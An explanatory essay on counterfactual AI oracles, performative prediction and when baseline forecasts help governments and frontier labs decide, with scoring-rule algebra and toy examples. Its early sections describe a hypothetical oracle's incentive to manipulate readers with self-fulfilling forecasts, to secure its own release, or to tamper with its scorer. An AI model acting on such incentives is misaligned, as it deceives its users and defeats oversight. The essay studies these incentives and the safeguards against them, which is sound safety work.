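# Counterfactual AI oracles in the hands of frontier labs and governments: when their forecasts stop helping decisions

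## How a counterfactual oracle works

A counterfactual oracle is an AI system that forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual kind as a way to get useful predictions from a very capable AI without giving it a reason to manipulate the people who ask. The design suits users who have little effect on what it forecasts. Governments and frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) often have a large effect, so it is far less clear how much they gain from consulting such an oracle.

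Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI how high unemployment will be in a year, and the AI answers 8 per cent. The ministry brings forward a programme of public works, and a year later the rate is 6 per cent. The forecast was two points too high, but the ministry brought the works forward to keep unemployment below the forecast. A frontier lab is in the same position if it asks how many serious cyberattacks criminals will carry out with its next model and then delays the release because of the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks generally hope for self-defeating prophecies.

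Machine-learning researchers call a prediction that changes the outcome it is about a performative prediction. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a sentence such as "I apologise" is a performative utterance because it performs an act instead of describing one. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then. Some of its examples are self-defeating, as when a navigation app names the fastest route out of a concert and the crowd takes it and jams it. Others are self-fulfilling, as when a bank's model rates a customer as likely to default and the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In some American school districts, a model identifies pupils who may not graduate so that the schools can help them. As in the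 finance ministry's case, the institution wants its own forecast to turn out wrong.

### Why a reward for accuracy goes wrong

The obvious way to train an oracle is to reward it when its forecasts come true. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected oracle asked whether a struggling company will go bankrupt within a week. If the oracle answers "yes", investors and other stakeholders may lose confidence, the company may fail as a result, and the oracle is rewarded. "No" might also have come true, but the reward would have been the same, so training doesn't favour the answer that keeps the company in business. If "yes" is more likely to come true when given, training favours "yes". The same could happen with a bank if a financial regulator acted on the forecast, which would make the problem a matter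 for government.

Here, an oracle has an "incentive" to give a certain answer if that answer earns the highest score, and we can predict a well-trained system's behaviour by assuming it gives that answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the word in this sense and traces the problem to the origin of the training labels, the correct answers from which a system learns. In ordinary supervised learning, the label doesn't depend on the system's answer. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a cat is "cat" whatever the classifier outputs. But a stock-price forecaster whose customers trade on its forecasts learns from prices that those trades have already moved.

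As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release, after which it would receive the largest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would give that answer. If its operators switched it off before anyone read its answer and gave it no reward, it would have no motive to manipulate anyone, but also no reason to answer correctly.

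### Erasure and automatic scoring

Their solution is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. One round, or episode, runs as follows.

1. The user asks about a quantity $F$ that a machine can look up later in a source named beforehand, such as the official unemployment rate for next December.
2. The oracle produces an answer $o$, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw that the oracle can neither predict nor influence decides whether an erasure takes place. The probability is small; Armstrong and O'Rourke fix no figure.
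4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read $o$.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads $o$. An automatic system stores it, waits until the value of $F$ is in, compares the two and pays the reward.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe the same procedure as flipping a biased coin to put the oracle into "read mode" or "reward mode". In read mode, people see the answer, so it can change the world, but the oracle gets zero reward whatever it answers. In reward mode, a better answer gets more reward, but nobody reads it, so it cannot change anything. The oracle therefore gains no reward in either mode from persuading readers to open the box.

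The oracle's answer therefore describes the erased world, which is the course of events that follows an erasure. A forecast of that world is called a baseline forecast. The finance ministry still writes a budget in the erased world, the one it would have written without the oracle's help, and a good baseline forecast of unemployment takes that budget into account. The user must also not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the second answer would bring back the influence that the erasure removed.

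Each time an answer is erased, the user goes without it. The oracle learns only from these erased episodes, because it gets no feedback when someone reads the answer. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs about a hundred thousand questions to get a thousand training episodes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model in which the machine works out its answer, so users in the real world read every answer they ask for. However, this means that no real erasure ever tests the answers.

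The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine learning terms, treating an erasure as simply the random selection of an episode for training. Since the oracle cannot tell in advance which episodes will be selected, it has no basis for behaving differently in the others. The post also lists problems that the design leaves unsolved. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than its score on the current question. A hostile party might also seize control of the scoring in the future that the oracle is predicting, and the oracle would then score best by giving the answers that party wants. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that neither happens and that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scorer.

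### What the oracle reports

The scoring rule has to give the oracle its best expected score for reporting what it actually expects. A proper scoring rule does this, provided the report does not affect the outcome. For a single number, Armstrong and O'Rourke define it as a function $S(F,o)$ whose expected value is highest when the report $o$ equals $\mathbb{E}(F)$, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

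The usual example is the negative squared error, $-(F-o)^2$. Say that unemployment will be 5 per cent with probability 0.7 and 9 per cent with probability 0.3, so that the expectation is 6.2. A report of 6.2 has an expected score of −3.36. A report of 5, the likelier outcome, expects −4.8, and a report of 9 expects −11.2. The general reason is that the expected score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-(F-o)^2] = -\mathrm{Var}(F) - (\mathbb{E}(F)-o)^2.$$

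The first part is the spread of the outcomes, which the report does not affect. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $o$ equals the expectation. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. With the plain distance $-|F-o|$, the best report in the example would be 5, and the ministry would not learn of the 30 per cent chance of 9.

Squared error belongs to a large family. Take any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$, which is to say a smooth curve that bends upwards, and let

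$$S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o).$$

This is the height, at the point $F$, of the tangent to the curve at $o$. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at $o$, so the expected score is at most $g(\mathbb{E}(F))$, and equals it only if $o = \mathbb{E}(F)$. With $g(o)=o^2$, the score is the negative squared error plus $F^2$, and the oracle cannot affect $F^2$ as long as nobody reads its answer.

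Now add the erasure. Write $E$ for the erasure event and let $I_E$ equal 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F,o),$$

and its expected value is the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure. The probability is a constant. Making erasures rarer shrinks every possible reward in the same proportion and leaves the best answer where it was. And because nobody reads $o$ when $E$ happens, $F$ does not depend on $o$ in those cases. The oracle does best with

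$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E),$$

the expected value of $F$ given that its answer goes unread. A user can ask several questions in one episode by adding up the scores, or can ask for the likeliest value of some variable together with its probability.

The same algebra shows what an oracle without erasures would be after. If people read $o$ and react to it, both parts of the expected score depend on the answer:

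$$-\mathrm{Var}(F \mid o) - (\mathbb{E}(F \mid o)-o)^2.$$

The oracle can then score well in two ways besides knowing the future. It can choose an answer that causes the outcome to match it, and it can choose one that makes the outcome easier to predict. A forecast of bankruptcy that investors believe can do both by driving the company into bankruptcy, where its share price is zero with hardly any spread.

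### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small oracle to show the difference between the two worlds. It was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an erasure hides the forecast, company number $i$ makes a profit of $26-i$, so the best company makes 25 and the worst makes nothing. If the public reads the forecast, investors and consumers respond to it, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 and receives a forecast of 6 makes $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$.

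The oracle's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the read episodes. A fully trained oracle forecasts the unpublished profit $u$. Under the rules, the published profit is then $0.7u + 0.6u = 1.3u$, so the forecast is too low by $0.3u$.

| Unpublished profit | Forecast | Profit after publication | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 56.25 |
| 15 | 15 | 19.5 | 20.25 |
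| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the questions cover all 26 companies equally often, the average of $u^2$ is 212.5 and the mean squared error is $0.09 \times 212.5$, or about 19.1. A typical miss is therefore about 4.4, on an average published profit of 16.25. More training would not help, because the oracle's forecasts are already exact for the world they describe.

The error may not matter to an investor. Publication multiplies every profit by 1.3, which does not change the companies' order, so the company with the highest forecast is still the one to buy, even though every forecast above zero is wrong. This depends on the public treating all the companies alike. If the public reads only the forecast for company 6, which would otherwise have made 20, that company makes 26 and overtakes company 1, whose forecast was not published and whose profit stays at 25. Whether an inaccurate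 forecast still supports the right choice therefore depends on how the user's actions relate to the quantity being forecast.

If an engineer repeatedly retrained the same network on the episodes in which people read its forecast, the forecasts would change. Publishing 6 leads to an outcome of 7.8, so the network learns to publish 7.8, which leads to 8.88. The forecasts climb towards 10.5, which comes true when published because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. Kehrenberg and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, and much of the research they survey looks for ways to reach such a point. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately gave up that kind of accuracy. Their oracle keeps forecasting 6, a figure that its publication does not affect. Either number would do little harm in the toy economy, but the company in the earlier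 example might have two stable forecasts, survival and bankruptcy, and scoring for accuracy alone would not favour survival over bankruptcy.

In 2019 Armstrong offered prize money for good questions to put to an oracle. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) warned entrants that a counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us", because it describes a world its readers do not live in. This is too pessimistic for the 26 companies, since a single factor of 1.3 connects the two worlds and anyone who knows it can convert the answer from one to the other. The finance ministry has no such factor, because the difference between its two worlds depends on what it does after reading the forecast, which it may not have decided when it asks.

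### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote about a hypothetical superintelligence. Some AI systems now forecast political and economic events about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance alone would easily produce (p = 0.935), though four of the ten still finished above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

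The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI models have probably tied with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record, though the human forecasts it used date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this conclusion because language models have not equalled the firm's superforecasters in its work for clients. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and concedes that its sample is small. There is less evidence on questions of the form "if this happens, what follows?". According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement.

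Tournament results are fairly good evidence about baseline forecasts in particular, because hardly anybody with power over the outcome acts on a bot's tournament entry. The outcome is therefore close to what it would have been if the entry had gone unread. Start-ups also refine their systems on events that the forecasts don't affect. The Hindustan Times describes how they give a bot a snapshot of old data, have it predict an event that has since taken place, and adjust its instructions in light of the result. Because the event was over before the bot made its forecast, the forecast cannot have influenced it, which is the same independence that erasures are meant to secure. Using past events also supplies more training episodes, which matters for a ministry that asks about unemployment four times a year and would otherwise have far too few to train on. But the method works only while the historical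 record is itself free of the influence of AI forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, thinks such forecasts probably already have a small effect on financial markets, because some of Mantic's customers trade on them.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of these start-ups, suggests in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the real difficulty may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts. There is little public documentation of how governments use them. The Straits Times mentions that Mantic has worked for the British government but gives no details. Even less is public about frontier labs, which publish a good deal about testing their models but almost nothing about whether they consult an AI forecaster before releasing a model.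 No government or lab has announced that it hides a random share of forecasts from itself in order to score them. The nearest thing to a documented case is the Bank of England, which, according to Dunn's *The silent coup* (2026), uses machine learning to inform its decisions on interest rates. Those decisions affect inflation, which a central bank has to forecast before it can set a rate.

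## When a forecast of an unread answer improves a decision

If a central bank reads an inflation forecast and then changes its interest rate, inflation will probably differ from the forecast. The forecast may still have helped the bank choose a better rate. The decision value of the forecast is the difference between the result the bank can expect when it chooses after reading the forecast and the result it can expect when it chooses without it.

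Write $a$ for the user's action and $\omega$ for all the relevant conditions that the action does not affect, such as the strength of consumer demand. Together they settle the outcome $F(a,\omega)$ and the user's payoff $U(a,\omega)$. Let $a_0$ be the default policy, which is what the user would do if an erasure hid the answer. A perfect baseline forecast is then $o = F(a_0,\omega)$. If the user responds to the answer $o$ with the action $a(o)$, the decision value is

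$$V = \mathbb{E}[U(a(o),\omega)] - \mathbb{E}[U(a_0,\omega)],$$

where both averages use the probabilities that the user assigns to the conditions before it asks. An erasure leaves the user with its default, and so with no gain. If erasures happen with probability $\varepsilon$, a question is therefore worth $(1-\varepsilon)V$, less the cost of asking.

A user that makes the best possible use of every answer obtains

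$$V^* = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\omega)\mid o]\Big] - \mathbb{E}[U(a_0,\omega)].$$

$V^*$ cannot be negative, because the user could keep to $a_0$ whatever the answer. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, give this as a general property of the value of information, and add that nobody should pay more for an imperfect observation of something than a perfect one is worth. But $V^*$ assumes that the user understands what the answer describes. The plain $V$ can be negative, because a user that misreads an accurate forecast can end up far worse off than if it had never asked.

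### Two sellers and one forecast

Suppose a large seller of some commodity affects its price. The price per tonne, in pounds, is 20 minus the quantity the seller brings to market, in thousands of tonnes. The seller's costs, in thousands of pounds, are half the square of that quantity. The seller doesn't know the figure is 20 and thinks 16 and 20 are equally likely. Its default is to sell 6 thousand tonnes, the best quantity for the average of 18. The oracle correctly forecasts a price of $20 - 6 = 14$ pounds.

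A tiny seller in the same market has costs of the same form, but measured in single tonnes and pounds. It takes the price of 14 as given, sells 14 tonnes and earns $14 \times 14 - 98 = 98$. Its sales lower the price by 1.4 pence, which it can ignore. Without the forecast it would have expected an average price of 12, sold 12 tonnes and earned 96.

If the large seller does the same and sells 14 units, the price falls to 6. Its revenue is 84 and its costs are 98, so it loses 14, whereas its default would have earned 66. But the seller can still use the forecast to work out the unknown figure. It knows that it would have sold 6 units by default and that each unit lowers the price by 1, so a forecast of 14 means the figure is 20. Its profit from selling $q$ units is then $(20-q)q - q^2/2$, which peaks at 66.7 when $q = 6.67$.

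If demand had been weak, the oracle would have forecast 10. The next table shows how much each seller gains over its default in both cases, in its own units.

| Seller and method | Gain if the forecast is 14 | Gain if the forecast is 10 | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny seller, forecast at face value | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large seller, forecast at face value | −80 | −32 | −56 |
| Large seller, correcting for its own effect | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

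The forecast is the same in every row and is always correct about the erased world. The large seller loses so much because its default of 6 already allowed for its effect on the price, and it ignores that effect when it takes the forecast at face value. Even after the correction, its gain looks small because selling more would lower its own price, so it changes its sales by only two-thirds of a unit. But that gain is 0.67 thousand pounds, or £667, compared with £2 for the tiny seller, so the large seller should still be willing to pay more for the forecast.

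### Small effects and separable effects

A baseline forecast may help a user whose action is only small or only separable, because the two properties solve different problems. An effect is separable if it adds a fixed amount to the outcome, whatever the unknown conditions turn out to be. The large seller's effect was separable but not small, and the seller still gained.

Suppose first that no action open to the user changes the outcome by more than $\delta$. The baseline forecast is then within $\delta$ of the truth whatever the user does, even if the effect varies with conditions. If one unit of the outcome is worth at most $L$ to the user, a user that treats the forecast as fixed misjudges the value of each action by at most $L\delta$. It might overrate the action it picks and underrate the best one, so it loses at most $2L\delta$.

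How small an effect has to be depends on the decision. Suppose each unit from a seller of intermediate size lowers the price by $k$ pounds, and the forecast is again 10 or 14 with equal probability. The seller's best default is $12/(1+k)$ units, which is 12 for the tiny seller and 6 for the large one.

| Fall in price per unit sold ($k$) | Decision value at face value | Decision value with correction |
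|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.67 |
| 0.142 | 0.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | −16.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −56.00 | 0.67 |

At $k = 0.01$ the seller loses almost nothing by ignoring its own effect. At $k = 0.1$ the loss is about a hundred times as large, and a seller with only a seventh of the large seller's influence would do equally well ignoring the forecast or believing it. An institution can therefore have too much influence to rely on an unadjusted baseline forecast long before it dominates the outcome.

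Separability works at any size. If the outcome is a part that depends on the conditions plus a part that depends on the action, $F(a,\omega) = B(\omega) + h(a)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[F(a,\omega)\mid o] = o + h(a) - h(a_0).$$

The unknown conditions cancel out. The user starts from the forecast, subtracts the effect of its default action and adds the effect of the action it is considering. If the oracle gives a range of outcomes with their probabilities, the user shifts every outcome by the same amount.

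The user has to know both $h$ and $a_0$. Suppose the large seller would have sold 8 units in the erased world but believes its default is 6. The oracle then forecasts 12, and the seller wrongly concludes that the unknown figure is 18. With $k = 1$, any error about the default causes an equal error about demand.

The correction works whenever the baseline outcome, together with what the user already knows, determines the outcome under every other action, even without strict separability. For example, the forecasts for the 26 fictional companies were convertible although publication raised each company's profit by a different amount.

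Even a perfect forecast of the outcome under the default policy may be worthless if the choice of policy has a large effect and the default outcome does not determine what the alternatives would produce. Suppose the finance ministry learns that unemployment will be 8 per cent under its default budget. A public works programme would lower the rate to 6 per cent if the cause is weak demand, but would change nothing if the unemployed lack the skills that employers want. The ministry thinks the two causes equally likely, and considers the programme's cost equivalent to one point of unemployment. The expected reduction is also one point, so the ministry is indifferent. The forecast has no decision value because it would be 8 per cent under either cause. If the ministry could learn the cause, it would build only when demand was weak, and would gain half a point on average.

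### Umbrellas and rain dances

Economists draw a related distinction between decisions that need a prediction and decisions that need knowledge of cause and effect. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only the chance of rain, while someone who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

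Let $X_0$ be the decision, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi(X_0,Y)$ the payoff. The effect of a slightly larger $X_0$ on the payoff has two parts:

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}.$$

The prediction term is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff at a given level of $Y$. The causation term is the effect that comes through a change in $Y$. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so $\partial Y/\partial X_0 = 0$ and only the prediction term remains. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so its owner has to predict $Y$. The rain dance has no direct payoff, so $\partial\pi/\partial X_0 = 0$, which leaves the causation term.

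Most decisions of powerful users contain both a prediction term and a causation term. A seller's payoff is $pq - q^2/2$, where $p$ is the price and $q$ is the quantity it sells. The prediction term is $p - q$, and for the large seller the causation term is $-q$. The tiny seller has no causation term, so it is right to sell until $q$ equals $p$. When the large seller copies this rule, it makes two mistakes: it uses a price that its own sales will change, and it leaves out the causation term. If it corrected only the first mistake, it would choose the quantity that equals the price resulting from its sales, which is 10. It would then earn 50, which is 16 less than by default, even though it used a correct price.

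Kleinberg and colleagues give a real example of an umbrella decision. About 500,000 patients a year on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, have a hip, knee or other joint replaced. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and recovery is slow and painful, so it makes sense only for someone who will live long enough to benefit. The researchers trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk of death, 24 per cent died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 4.2 per cent of all patients. The researchers estimated that operating on patients of about median risk instead of this group would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived.

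The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. Including those deaths would have brought back the causation term, because the surgeon's decision would have affected the outcome. They could remove the term this way because few later deaths depend on the operation. A government deciding whether to tighten credit has no comparable way to exclude its own effect on next year's inflation.

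The derivative also shows that a user may be able to correct a forecast perfectly and still have no use for it. Suppose that public works always cut unemployment by two points, and that every point does the same harm. The effect is separable, so the ministry can subtract two points from any baseline forecast to get the forecast with the works. But the works are worth building if avoiding two points of unemployment is worth more than they cost, whether unemployment would otherwise be 5 per cent or 8. The forecast never changes the decision, so its decision value is zero.

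The forecast becomes useful if each point of unemployment does more harm when the rate is high. Suppose the harm is the square of the rate. Going from 8 to 6 per cent then removes $64 - 36 = 28$ units of harm, while going from 5 to 3 removes only $25 - 9 = 16$. If the works cost the equivalent of 25 units of harm, the ministry should build them when the baseline forecast is above 7.25 per cent. The ministry now needs to know what the unemployment rate would be without the works, as well as how much the works would lower it.

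Even when an action has only a small effect on an outcome, the decision to take it can depend on that effect. A quarter-point change in interest rates may move inflation by only a few tenths of a point, so the baseline forecast of inflation stays nearly right. But the central bank's whole reason for changing the rate is to move inflation. In the bound $2L\delta$, $\delta$ is small but $L$ is large. The bank may well learn from the forecast that it has a problem, but it needs other evidence to judge how far a change in the rate would solve it.

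The same forecast may be enough to guide one decision but not another. A frontier lab that has a forecast of how many cyberattacks will follow its next release can use it to decide how many staff to hire to handle victims' reports, because hiring them hardly affects how many attacks take place. To decide whether to delay the release to prevent attacks, the lab needs to know how many attacks the delay would prevent.

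### What to ask a perfect forecaster

Decision analysts reached a similar rule by imagining a clairvoyant who is never wrong. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) describes the value of clairvoyance as the most a decision maker should pay to observe something uncertain before deciding. The calculation works only for quantities that the decision does not affect. Heckerman and Shachter call a quantity unresponsive if, in every possible state of the world, it has the same value whatever the decision maker does.

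Their example of a responsive quantity is the number of eggs in an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook has to decide whether to add a sixth, which may be bad. The cook can't learn the final number before deciding, because if the clairvoyant said "six", the cook could throw the last egg away and make the answer false. The clairvoyant could tell the cook whether the sixth egg is bad, because the cook's choice doesn't affect that, and knowing it would help the cook decide.

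In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) build the same restriction into a formal framework for AI safety. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision marks something the decision maker observes before deciding. Information about a variable has value if adding an arrow from it to the decision raises the best achievable expected payoff. Their definition excludes variables that the decision affects, because the new arrow would close a loop.

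A lab that has not yet set its release date can therefore ask the clairvoyant how many attacks there would be if it kept to its present plan, but not how many there will be, because the actual number depends on what the lab decides after hearing the answer. Erasure turns the question about actual attacks into the one about the present plan. The reader's decision does not affect the quantity that the counterfactual oracle forecasts, so one can compute the decision value of its answer without circularity.

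The price of this is that the user learns about only one of its options. Heckerman and Shachter show what the full answer would contain with the example of a smoker who may continue or quit. Whether the smoker gets lung cancer depends on the choice, so a clairvoyant cannot simply announce it beforehand. But the complete list of what would happen under each choice does not depend on the choice. There are four possible lists:

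| Type of smoker | If the smoker continues | If the smoker quits |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by quitting | Cancer | No cancer |
| Healthy either way | No cancer | No cancer |
| Ill either way | Cancer | Cancer |
| Harmed by quitting | No cancer | Cancer |

If the smoker's default is to continue, a baseline forecast fills in the middle column. A forecast of cancer doesn't settle whether quitting would help, because the smoker could be someone whom quitting would save or someone who will fall ill either way. A test of how vulnerable the smoker's lungs are to tobacco would give some evidence about the whole row. When an effect is separable and the user knows its size, the user can work out one column from the other, which is why the large seller needed only the price at its default.

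Everitt and colleagues also prove which observations can have value, given only the structure of the diagram. An observation can help only if it gives the decision maker information, beyond what they already observe, about a part of the payoff that the decision can still change. A seller who already knows the demand for its product learns nothing from the forecast of 14, even if it is accurate. A baseline forecast can therefore add less when an institution already knows more about the conditions it faces.

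A baseline forecast describes the results of the default and leaves the reader free to choose something else. This differs from the cases philosophers discuss in which people know in advance what their own choice will cause. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such foreknowledge poses no new problem for causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause.

### Patients, job-seekers and founders

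A baseline forecast can also mislead an institution that is deciding whom to help. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, they would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

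Their diagnosis is that such a prediction describes what will happen "if you proceed as usual". Let $Y^1$ be the outcome with treatment and $Y^0$ the outcome without it, and let $D$ be 1 if the patient receives treatment and 0 otherwise. An ordinary forecast estimates

$$Y = Y^1 D + Y^0(1-D),$$

which mixes the effect of the illness with a guess about what the doctors will do. They would have the model report $Y^0$ and $Y^1$ separately. They call these counterfactual outcomes, but they use the word differently from the designers of counterfactual oracles. They mean the outcome under each action, whether or not anyone reads a forecast.

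Their criticism fully applies to baseline forecasts, because the erased world is one in which the user proceeds as usual. Suppose one patient has a 5 per cent risk of dying in intensive care and a 30 per cent risk at home, and the hospital's default is intensive care. Another patient has a 5 per cent risk at home, and the default is to send that patient home. The oracle correctly forecasts 5 per cent for both, but this is the risk in intensive care ($Y^1$) for the first patient and the risk at home ($Y^0$) for the second. A hospital that forgets which default each forecast assumes will treat the two patients alike.

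The argument is just as strong for job-seekers. When an employment office learns that a worker is at high risk of long-term unemployment, one caseworker may conclude that the case is urgent and another that it is hopeless. The forecast supports neither conclusion, because it doesn't give separate estimates of the worker's prospects with and without training. In earlier work, Zezulka and Genin estimated both outcomes from Swiss data and found that training tended to help high-risk workers more. They also found that giving these workers the training places narrowed the gap between women's and men's chances of finding work without raising long-term unemployment overall. Risk scores alone would not have shown that these two aims were compatible.

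Zezulka and Genin accept that some decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, need only a plain forecast, and they leave open how many. They also assume that reporting $Y^0$ and $Y^1$ does not change either outcome. This assumption would fail if doctors became careless after hearing that a patient would do well in hospital, or if the patient overheard a grim forecast and responded worse to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think such effects are minor when the people who decide handle the forecast discreetly and do not give the treatment themselves.

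Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that once people read an answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 10 per cent might make itself true, and so might one of 90 per cent. Heitzig therefore wants the oracle to describe the world in which people have read its answer, and he proposes that it report a set of probabilities instead of one.

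Heitzig is right that whoever reads the forecast is no longer in the situation it describes, where the answer is erased unread. The forecast can still be useful. Once the large seller decides to sell 6.67 units instead of 6, it will no longer get the forecast price of 14, but it can still use that price to work out the demand. Heitzig's objection rules out treating the answer as a prediction of what will actually happen. The user can still treat it as evidence unless reading it changes the outcome in ways that the user cannot work out.

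A user can check this by asking what would happen if it read the forecast and then did what it would have done anyway. If the large seller reads the forecast of 14 and sells its usual 6 units, it gets 14. Reading the forecast has only given it the chance to choose differently, and the formulas for decision value hold unchanged. If the founder reads a forecast of 10 per cent and carries on as planned, her investors may still withdraw. The outcome then depends on whether people have read the answer, as well as on the action and the conditions. Nothing she does can restore the world that the oracle described, and knowing what she would have done by default is not enough to correct the forecast.

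Zezulka and Genin are therefore right about decisions in which a forecast matters only through the action that somebody takes after reading it. These include admitting patients, assigning training places, choosing which banks to inspect and, for a lab, deciding in private whether to delay a model. The user then has to compare outcomes under different actions, and a baseline forecast supplies one of them. Heitzig is right about decisions in which belief itself strongly affects the outcome, such as a start-up's search for money or a government's public statement about the safety of a bank. If the question is not performative, the two sides agree, because Heitzig proves that his set then shrinks to the single ordinary estimate, which a counterfactual oracle would also report.

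The same institution can face both kinds of decision with one forecast. If a lab's managers read a forecast of the number of cyberattacks in private and don't change their release date, the number of attacks should match the forecast. If they publish the forecast, criminals may use it to choose a model and customers may strengthen their defences. The number of attacks could then differ from the forecast even if the release date stays the same.

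## Stating what the user would do if the answer were erased

A lab that has read a forecast in private can work out what it implies for each option only if the lab knows its own default policy, and often it doesn't. A finance ministry asked in January what it would do about unemployment without the oracle's help might have to say that the cabinet hadn't discussed it. But the oracle's answer describes a year in which the cabinet did discuss it and settled on something. The more power the ministry has over unemployment, the more the answer depends on what the cabinet decided.

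Write the outcome as a background plus an effect times an action:

$$F = B + k\,a.$$

Here $B$ is what happens if the user does nothing, $a$ is how much the user does, and $k$ is the change in the outcome per unit of action. In the erased world the action is the default $a_0$. If $k$ is a known constant, the oracle reports

$$o = \mathbb{E}(B\mid E) + k\,\mathbb{E}(a_0\mid E).$$

For a small investor $k$ is close to zero and the second term disappears. For a government or a frontier lab the second term can be as large as the first, and the oracle is then largely forecasting the behaviour of the institution that consults it. The uncertainty about the erased world splits up in a similar way:

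$$\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E) = \mathrm{Var}(B\mid E) + k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_0\mid E) + 2k\,\mathrm{Cov}(B,a_0\mid E).$$

The middle term comes from doubt about what the user would do. Because $k$ is squared, a user with ten times the effect adds a hundred times as much variance for the same doubt. The last term appears because a default policy usually responds to the background. For example, ministries tend to spend more when jobs are scarce.

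### Undecided users and successful policies

Suppose that without public works unemployment will be either 6 or 8 per cent, with equal probability, and that the works would take off two points. In the erased world the cabinet is as likely to build as not, for reasons that have nothing to do with the economy. If the oracle foresees both the economy and the cabinet's decision, it gives one of these answers:

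| Rate without works | Forecast if the cabinet would build | Forecast if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 |

Half the time the forecast is 6, and the ministry can't tell whether the economy is healthy or the forecast includes the effect of the works. If the cabinet had decided beforehand whether it would carry out the works, every forecast would have revealed the state of the economy. If the works could lower the figure by only a tenth of a point, the four possible forecasts would be 5.9, 6, 7.9 and 8, and the cabinet's indecision would hardly matter.

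The oracle may not be able to foresee the cabinet's decision either. With a background of 8, it would then report the average, 7, which is not the rate in either case. If the ministry asked for the full range of outcomes, it would learn that 6 and 8 are equally likely, but it would still have to work out that which one occurs depends on the cabinet's decision.

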